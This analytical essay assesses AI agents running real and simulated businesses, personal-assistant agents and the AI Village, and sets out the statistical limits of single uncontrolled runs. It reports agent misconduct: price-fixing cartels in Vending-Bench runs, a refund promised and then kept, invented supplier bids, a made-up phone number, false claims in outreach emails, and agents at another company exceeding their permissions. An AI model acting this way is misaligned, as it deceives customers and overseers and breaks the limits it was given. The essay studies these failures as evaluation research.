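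Andon Labs was also running machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine, but does not give the profit. In June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine had done so well that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. That may be true of an office fridge, where even an excellent shopkeeper can do little to improve results.

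### A boutique and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that depend on walk-in customers. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. The store, Andon Market, opened in April and sells books, candles, prints and games. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast the store would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

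The founders were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday in the shop's fifth month and found no other customers. Screens in the shop showed $60,000 of the original money left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month on average, though Luna must have spent some of the money at the start on stock and a mural.

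Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written for the staff. Months later, an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and still had the job. Luna had sent warnings and arranged extra training but never applied the policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The policy had been in Luna's memory all along, but nothing had prompted it to look. Village agents relearned lessons they had already written down for the same reason. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Two months earlier, he had told Fortune that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, but in this case people at the company prompted the decision and had the final say.

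The other business, a café in Stockholm, had a promising start. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, an agent called Mona turned the lease into a list of priorities, advertised jobs within days and hired two baristas. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that the café opened on 18 April 2026 and drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. Sales passed $4,000 in the first fourteen days, but roughly 30 per cent of that came from two deals, and a café cannot count on many more like them. One man paid $952 for 300 free coffees for other people, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it.

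The Associated Press reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that by May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setting up, which makes the café's finances look worse than they were. Mona's list of priorities included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending if it came out of the same budget.

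The repeated ordering mistakes are more informative. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets" the order (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

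In November the café still had not made a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it was selling to fewer than ten people on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The fall from between 50 and 80 customers suggests that most of the early ones came out of curiosity. It is hard to tell whether Mona's management also got worse, because a café with outdoor seating would probably have fewer customers in a Swedish November than in spring.

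### What a balance can measure

An agent cannot improve a business's running balance by claiming success, just as it could not change the printing company's records in the Village's merchandise contest. The running balance also shows when things went wrong, whereas a fundraiser's total mostly shows how the fundraiser ended.

The agent also makes the same kinds of decisions repeatedly. A café needs bread every morning, so an observer can see whether Monday's mistake recurs on Tuesday. Most Village goals offer few chances to see this, because an agent chooses a charity or a venue once. Customers also argue, ask for refunds and try tricks, while the charities that the Village agents wrote to mostly did not reply. Anthropic learned how quickly Claudius went back on its decision about discounts only because employees kept asking for them.

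| Business | Period | Agents | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | About a month in spring 2025 | One | Restocked the fridge, supplied the goods | Loss |
| Office shops, second phase | Several months, reported in December 2025 | Three | Restocked, checked purchases, resolved disputes | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | One | Ran the shop floor, reviewed a dismissal | $100,000 reduced to $60,000 by September |
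| Andon Café | Since April 2026 | One | Made and served the coffee | No profit by November |

The balance reflects everyone's work, though, and the staff can protect it from the agent's mistakes. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He called Luna a "decent manager" but also told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

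Andon Labs also bears risks that an ordinary owner could not ignore. It employs the shop's workers itself and guarantees their pay. A shop that depended on its sales would have had to close or change course sooner. Whether the café broke even on a given day may depend on whether one counts the model's cost.

Publicity also distorts the result. Andon Market's home page advertised that the shop had been on the front page of the New York Times, and few new boutiques get that kind of coverage. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, the company behind it. That is too harsh, since the forgotten policy is a useful finding, but Andon Labs does benefit from the attention even while the shop loses money. Customers drawn by the publicity may not return. "The novelty brings people in once," according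 to Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice after 13 days of business.

Early sales therefore probably overstate how well the agents ran these businesses. The later losses aren't a fair measure either, because nobody gave a human manager the same budget and lease for comparison, and a person who opened a gift shop on the same street might also have lost $40,000.

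### The same business many times over

Andon Labs can repeat its simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, some of which try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

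The models are improving but remain far below that. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives scores from earlier in 2026 of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best of these is 13 per cent of the human estimate. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record with a mean of $11,182. In that version of the test, several models compete in one market, so the two Claude scores may not be comparable, because rivals can take an agent's customers or help it keep prices high.

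Results for the same model can vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the original version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Steel.dev, a site that describes agent benchmarks, attributes these failures to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and "meltdown" loops that have nothing to do with the business. The models rarely recovered from these loops. Because each run repeated the same task, the differences came largely from chance, such as an unlucky choice of words one day that the agent then built on.

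The failures also had no clear connection to how full the context window was, and the agents had unlimited external memory. This casts some doubt on Hanna Petersson's explanation for the gloves and napkins. Mona may well have forgotten its earlier orders, but if the problem was that it didn't look them up, a larger context window would not necessarily have helped. Luna's attendance policy is similar evidence. However, the benchmark tested older models in different software, so its results can't establish what happened in Stockholm.

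Suppose that a model fails in one run out of five. If Andon Labs opens a single shop with it, the model has an 80 per cent chance of looking competent and a 20 per cent chance of looking hopeless, and neither result would be enough to work out the failure rate. Even an average over five runs can hide a difference that would matter greatly to the owner of a real shop, because a mean of $8,000 could come from five similar years or from four years that ended with $10,000 and one that ended with nothing.

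The agents' conduct also varies between runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations. Someone who watched only one of those runs would have had a one in four chance of seeing no cartel. Even 12 runs is a small sample, compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. A real shop's results also depend on chance factors such as its location or a newspaper article, so Andon Market's balance should not be taken as typical of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

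One weakness of the simulation is that its customers aren't real. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Claude Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Both agents were determined to make a profit, unlike Claudius with its tungsten cubes. It is unclear whether the models have become more ruthless or behave differently towards simulated customers. Luna was patient for months with an employee who was nearly always late, which suggests that a recent Claude model can still be lenient with people.

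### A village of personal agents

An experiment in California gave agents a different job: helping the people around them. From 30 May to 27 June 2026, the organization Edge City held a temporary community called Edge Esmeralda in Healdsburg. More than 500 people were expected to come for part or all of the month. Those who stayed several days could claim a personal agent that had its own memory and was reached through the messaging app Telegram. Cosmos Institute, one of the partners, reported 239 agents in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*.

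The agents read the calendar, recommended talks and replied to invitations. They also used a service called Index Network to look for people their owners might want to meet. Residents told their agents about 505 wishes, from finding a co-founder to rehoming a large dog. The service found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents negotiated with each other over whether to pursue them. The agents proposed 572 of these to the people concerned, who accepted 147, about a quarter. Accepting started a chat, so the figure does not measure how many met.

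Very little of this required an agent to work on one thing for long. Of the 11,593 negotiations, 82 per cent ended within two exchanges, and the median negotiation that led to an accepted connection took 4.9 seconds. After a match was found, the two people took a median of 20 hours to both agree to it. Residents sent their agents 4,866 messages, about 20 per agent over the month, and many were practical questions such as where to find dinner.

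The agents kept track of wishes that people might have let drop. One reminded its owner of a talk he had wanted to attend but had forgotten. Another mentioned its owner's idea of a trip to the coast in private conversations with other agents, until a resident who had heard of the plan that way set up a group for it. A busy person might value this more than a clever strategy, but it shows a good memory for someone else's goals rather than strategic persistence. The agents did not have to find a new method after an old one had failed, and when a wish led nowhere, their owners could pursue it themselves or forget about it.

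The agents also helped distribute $10,000 of community money. Residents created 82 AI personas with values of their own, which assessed 35 proposals in ten rounds of $1,000 each. The residents did not confirm the final allocation. One resident said their persona had voted much as they would have, an encouraging sign that it represented them faithfully. But each round was a separate decision, so the personas did not have to pursue a goal for weeks.

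The 147 connections also don't show how much the agents added to the community's social life. The residents ate together and went to the same talks, so some of these pairs would have met anyway. In a plan published before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. Even if they did, the agents might not be the cause, because people who want to meet others are probably more likely to use one. The organizers could avoid this problem at the next event by withholding a random half of the matches and counting how many of those pairs meet without help.

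## What can be concluded from uncontrolled runs

The organizers of Edge Esmeralda could learn what their agents contribute by withholding half of the matches at random. AI Digest can't do the same, because there is only one AI Village. Tekofsky's review of 2025 calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment" and warns that other runs might have turned out entirely differently. But it also says that Claude models led on nearly every goal and that agents improved substantially during the year, and an existence proof isn't enough to support either claim.

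### What one success proves

A single uncontrolled run can show that something is possible. The evening in Dolores Park showed that AI agents can get people to attend an event, and that remains true even if nobody ever repeats it. But an accurate statement of the result has to include the help the agents received. An organizer told them to stop looking for a venue, and the day before the event a volunteer offered to host it.

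Failures prove less than successes. If an agent fails to open a shop, that shows only that such an agent can fail. The same model might have succeeded on another run or with better tools.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend experiments of this kind in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Tekofsky is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the Village. They argue that an early warning about a new ability requires only evidence of what agents can do under favourable conditions, since what they can do there today may soon be widespread. A handful of runs can provide that evidence, and people may help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

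The researchers' own first test shows how to draw careful conclusions from an uncontrolled run. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own rules or a software crash, and the fifth was needed because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number. Because the researchers recorded each intervention and its cause, readers can see what the agent did without help.

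The Village's organizers intervene in the public chat, so their help is recorded, but summaries tend to omit it. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of similar experiments lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only", although the organizers usually send one to four steering messages a week.

### Whether something is common

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at a goal and succeeds. Its observed success rate is 100 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The lower limit is the rate at which a result this good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For *n* successes in *n* attempts, it is the value of *p* that solves

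pⁿ = 0.025

With one attempt, *p* is simply 0.025. More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0 to 97.5% |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48 to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 19 to 81% |
| 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |

An agent would need six successes in a row to show that it succeeds more than half the time. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent and alike, but the Village's goals are not independent and differ from one another. Even the two charity fundraising goals, which had the same wording, differed in almost everything else.

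Most of the roughly 300 emails about the benefits website and the puzzle game contained false claims, so false claims were clearly common in that run. But four Claude agents wrote the emails in two weeks, and some of the agents had the same false story about Heifer International in their notes. The emails are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often AI agents make false claims outside that campaign.

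A finding is more convincing if the behaviour recurs with different models, on different goals and in somebody else's experiment. The habit of writing documents that nobody uses meets this standard. It appeared in both fundraisers, and Kozobarich describes a related result from TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artifacts for each other. The artifacts helped to preserve knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them. In one condition, where the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative, the agents produced more but put less effort into gathering resources and navigating, and their society became less stable. It is therefore reasonable to call the habit common among agents, though its frequency is unknown.

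### Which model is better

If two equally good models each succeed half the time and get one attempt each, there is a 50 per cent chance that one succeeds and the other fails, making one look better. Even if one model always succeeded and the other never did, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would need four runs of each to give a p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Kapoor and colleagues accept that evaluations like theirs cannot cleanly rank models, because the same agent's results can vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other.

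Tekofsky's claim that Claude agents led on nearly every goal is stronger evidence than a single contest because it covers many goals. But the Village also had many Claude agents. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside account of one day in November 2025, lists ten agents that had started blogs, five of them Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most popular blog, but if all ten agents had been equally good, a Claude model would still have come first half the time. Two of the four agents in the merchandise contest were also Claude models.

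Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole year's results, since Tekofsky names only two goals that another company's model clearly won. A better explanation is that the same few agents kept competing with the same strengths. The early Claude models were better than their rivals at clicking buttons, which helps with running a shop, playing a game and publishing a blog. The record supports the claim that Claude models did best in the Village in 2025, but not that they are more persistent than other models.

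*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation designed to compare models, has a similar gap. It ran five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions. The agents had more than 120 tools and could pass laws by a 70 per cent vote, including laws that created or deleted agents. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the entire population.

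We can't confidently attribute the differences between the towns to the models, even though nothing else differed by design. Each model had only one town, so we don't know how far two towns with the same model would have diverged. If a few unlucky votes can ruin a town, some of the differences came from luck. The same caution applies to the finding that agents behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. That finding does fit what happened in the Village, where o3's false beliefs spread to the other companies' models.

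### Whether models are improving

Repeated tests such as the simulated vending business, and newer models' results in the goal-drift studies, show that models have improved since April 2025. The Village can add evidence about whether the improvement extends to vague goals and real websites.

Tekofsky's main evidence is three comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, and the newer model did better in each. If there had been no improvement, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. Tekofsky also chose the comparisons after seeing the results, which makes three out of three more likely. But the differences were large. GPT-5.2, for example, never drifted into spreadsheets the way o3 did.

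The newer agents also had stronger colleagues. The organizers now usually split the Village into two chat rooms, according to the FAQ in the project's newsletter, AI Village. One room has the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-source model, and the other has the rest, so a new model tends to start with the strongest colleagues available while its predecessor works with other older models. The organizers have also removed agents that misled the others, such as o3. Later agents may stay on task partly because other agents no longer distract them with errands such as looking for a contact list.

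The outside world changed too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the internet contains more information each year, so a test repeated a year later isn't the same test. A later agent might find a published account of how an earlier one solved the problem. The fundraising agents of 2026 could have done this but didn't, and an observer couldn't have known that from the final result alone.

### A million actions from one village

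AI Digest's published data contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, from roughly 37,000 sessions, 31 agents and 45 goals. But all of it appears to come from one village, so it doesn't solve the problem of small samples. AI Digest's description of the data shows only one row in the file that lists the villages.

The agents' actions are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it. Four agents each spent more than eight hours looking for o3's contact list. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's later pace, that would be over 5,000 recorded actions, all resulting from one false claim. Counting them as 5,000 separate decisions to search would make a single mistake look like a general tendency.

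Statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of actions, *m* is the number per agent, and *ρ* measures how alike one agent's actions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different agents) to 1 (identical). If the 31 agents had taken equal numbers of actions, *m* would be about 36,800. The 1.14 million actions would then be equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones if *ρ* were 0.01, and about 310 if it were 0.1. Nobody has published the real value of *ρ*, which would differ between behaviours. Even these estimates of independent actions are too high, because the formula treats the agents as independent of each other, although they read the same chat.

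How much we can learn from the data therefore depends on the question. AI Digest has recorded 358,414 actions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than enough to measure how often this agent misclicks. But the actions all come from one agent with one memory, so they count as only one case when we ask whether the model tends to conclude that someone is sabotaging its computer. Closing the chat to visitors in 2025 was likewise one event, however many messages came before and after it.

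*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on a more varied collection of 345,667 recorded runs from 21 benchmarks. The researchers kept 27,803 of them, about 8 per cent, because a smaller, balanced sample makes it easier to distinguish a model's habits from the demands of a particular task. They took at most 30 runs from each group, balanced successes and failures where they knew the outcomes, and required every model to appear in at least two categories of task. The final set covers 80 models and 50 harnesses, or scaffolds. It excludes runs with several agents, so the Village's data would not have qualified.

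### Influences that changed together

The summer of 2025 shows how hard it is to explain a change in the agents' behaviour. Between late June and the end of August, the organizers closed the chat to visitors, set new goals, extended the working day from two hours to three, and increased the number of agents from four to seven. If the agents became more independent that summer, any of these changes or the newer models could be the reason.

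An agent's memory causes a similar problem. Two agents that have been in the Village for a year have different models and different notes, and either could cause a difference in their behaviour.

Steering by the organizers is harder to correct for than a change to the scaffold, because they send messages when agents are confused or have strayed far from the goal. The worst weeks are therefore likely to have the most messages, and a simple comparison could suggest that help makes agents perform worse. Leaving out the weeks with help would also skew the results, because it would remove many of the failures.

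The organizers say they can report only a fraction of what happens, and they naturally pick what is interesting. With 27 agents running, an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening to each agent in a given week will happen about once a month, which is often enough to write about regularly. The same applies to successes. If the agents had only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 45 goals, there would still be a 68 per cent chance of at least one success to report.

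Gemini 2.5 Pro has probably received the most attention of any agent in the Village. Five of the about two dozen posts on the Village listed on AI Digest's website have Gemini in the title. Its troubles are real and well documented, but readers who know the Village through these posts will overestimate how much time the average agent spends writing manifestos.

### Agents that suspect a test

By late 2025, agents often assumed that they were in training or being evaluated. Tekofsky quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as 31 December 2025 "in this simulation". An agent that thinks its donors are simulated may care less about misleading them. It might also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is grading it.

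Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that this does little harm to a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. This is right about the app, but strategic persistence is partly about what an agent does when it could stop, and knowing about the evaluation may change that. For example, the researchers told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up a phone number instead of asking for one.

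The Village also gives its agents no reward for success. In 2026, the Village's team asked why their agents had not become desperate when given the goal of reducing global poverty. The question followed an incident at an AI company in which agents working mostly on impossible tasks had gone beyond what they were allowed to do. The team hypothesized that impossible goals push agents into misconduct when training or selection depends on success. Neither depends on success in the Village, and the agents probably know this.

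The hypothesis is plausible but has little support so far. The team says none of its agents acted improperly over the poverty goal, yet while pursuing it Claude agents told charities that Heifer International was using their tool. That is much milder than breaking security rules, but it is still misconduct under pressure to get results. The team also cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to find almost any task impossible and did despair. This fits the idea that despair leads to bad behaviour, but counts against the idea that agents without rewards are safe from despair. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the Village always keeps its safeguards against hacking on, and its agents can write to a help desk.

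The hypothesis is also in some tension with Tekofsky's observation, because an agent that believes, even mistakenly, that it is in training has reason to expect a reward for success. Both may be true of different agents or at different times. To find out, researchers would have to vary what they tell agents about the consequences of failing. Even that would not reproduce the effect of being rewarded for success thousands of times in training.

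### The second scaffold and the open data

AI Digest has tried to answer a main objection, that poor software might be holding the agents back. It added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months, the organizers did not notice a major difference between the two copies. They conclude that the Village's scaffold is unlikely to hide much of what the models can do, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives, but they accept that software built for a particular task would often do better.

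This is useful evidence, including on the problem of memory. The two copies had separate histories, so if competence depended heavily on what an agent happened to write in its notes, we would expect theirs to have diverged. But this was only one pair of agents, and the organizers judged them by impression. They would probably have noticed if one copy had achieved twice as much as the other, but might well have missed a difference of a fifth. The copies also worked in the same Village, where one could benefit from the other's work. Similar competence also doesn't rule out different habits, which matter more for persistence.

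AI Digest's dated change log partly solves the problem of changing scaffolds. A researcher who finds that agents became less idle in a certain month can check whether the automatic nudge was introduced at the same time. If only one thing changed that week, comparing the days before and after is fairly informative. The log can't separate the effects of changes that happened together, as in the summer of 2025.

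Outsiders can use the data to check AI Digest's accounts, which is rare for experiments of this kind. Researchers must apply for access, describe what they plan to do, and agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission. The organizers would like to know, for example, which agents exaggerate their success the most. Researchers could find out by comparing a random sample of announcements with the screenshots. They could also use the roughly 165,000 stored memories to measure how often rewriting a memory turns a doubtful statement into a certain one. Both results would apply only to these agents in this Village.

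So far outsiders have mostly written case studies. Kozobarich and Horwitz wrote theirs after watching the agents for many hours, and floomf2653 worked out the history of the unpaid loan from the recordings. Independent observers can correct the organizers' mistakes, but they are also drawn to the strangest agents. No research paper seems to have used the full dataset to test a hypothesis yet, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. This may soon change, because AI Digest has held a hackathon and now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the data.

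### A stronger test

The existing data come from a single Village, and further analysis cannot replace repeated runs. Someone would have to run the same goal many times with fresh copies of one model, each starting with an empty memory.

The goal would have to be repeatable across runs. Eighty charity fundraisers would compete for the same donors, and agents running the later ones would find the earlier ones online. A small business with simulated customers and separate accounts for each run would work better. On the third day, the researchers would disable the service the agent relied on most, such as its payment provider, and leave at least one alternative available. This would test strategic persistence directly, because the agent would have to pursue the same goal by a different method.

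In half of the runs, the agents would keep their notes from day to day. In the other half, the scaffold would erase the notes each night and leave only the goal and the files on the computer. Within each group, half of the runs would use a single agent and half a team of four. The researchers would assign runs to these conditions at random and complete them all in the same few weeks, with the same version of the model and the scaffold. Any suspicion among the agents that they were being tested would then affect all the conditions, so it would be less likely to explain a difference between them.

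Staff would answer requests for help from a written sheet, so that the same request always gets the same answer, and would log every use of it. Before the first run, the researchers would define success, for example as a set number of completed orders by the deadline, counted from records that the agents can't edit. People who don't know which condition a run belongs to would decide matters of judgement, such as whether the agent had reported its progress truthfully. Trial runs beforehand, which Kapoor and colleagues recommend, would show whether the task is too easy or the software is broken.

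The test also needs a human baseline, without which a low recovery rate could be mistaken for poor performance. Suppose 40 per cent of agents recover from the loss of their payment provider. That would be close to human performance if only half of the people given the same computer, instructions and hours recovered.

How many runs are necessary depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs succeed without notes and 60 per cent with them. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm, meaning each of the two groups compared, is

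n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold for false alarms, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 42 runs per arm. A version with a correction for small samples gives 49. A team of four counts as one run, because its members influence each other.

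The same 84 runs can be used for both comparisons. With 21 runs in each of the four conditions, 42 runs with notes could be compared with 42 without, and 42 runs by lone agents with 42 by teams. Finding out whether notes help teams more than lone agents would take about four times as many runs, if that difference were equally large. Small effects also take many runs to detect, and a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would require 356 per arm.

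Such a test would lose some of what makes the Village interesting, such as real people writing angry posts about unsolicited email or turning up with leftover pizza. Kapoor and colleagues accept weak comparisons for the sake of realism because they think standardization is part of what limits benchmarks. The Village is good for finding failures that nobody thought to test for, and researchers can then use controlled experiments to learn how often those failures happen and why.

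### What it would cost

The Village costs about $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure. If that pays for 15 agents running four hours each weekday, or about 1,300 agent-hours a month, each agent-hour costs just under $8. The FAQ also mentions the newer eight-hour day, and if the figure covers that schedule, the cost per agent-hour is half as much.

Suppose each run lasts two working weeks at four hours a day, or 40 hours. A lone agent would then cost about $300 and a team of four about $1,200. The 84 runs would use 8,400 agent-hours and cost about $65,000 at the higher price, or six and a half months of the Village's budget. The comparison would be fairer if each lone agent got as many working hours as a whole team, but this would raise the total to about $103,000. These are rough averages, and the newest models may cost several times as much as the Village's typical agent.

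Setup work and human participants would add to the cost of computing. Setting up one agent for the iPhone app took Kapoor and colleagues about eight hours. At that rate, 84 runs would take 672 hours, although scripts could do much of the setup after the first few runs. Paying 42 people $30 an hour to attempt the same task for 40 hours each would add about $50,000. The whole experiment would probably cost between $100,000 and $250,000, a small fraction of the $4 million a year that Kokotajlo suggested for the Village in *My pitch for the AI Village*. Detecting the smaller rise, from 30 to 40 per cent, would cost about $550,000 in computing alone.

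A researcher could start smaller, with ten runs of one agent, using the same model, the same goal and an empty memory each time. This would cost about $3,000. The runs would give only a rough success rate, since five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. But they would show how much the same agent varies between multi-week runs, which nobody can learn from watching a single Village. Researchers may already be able to do this through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to its project description, *AI Village*, participants whose projects are approved can run experiments with the Village's setup and computing budget.
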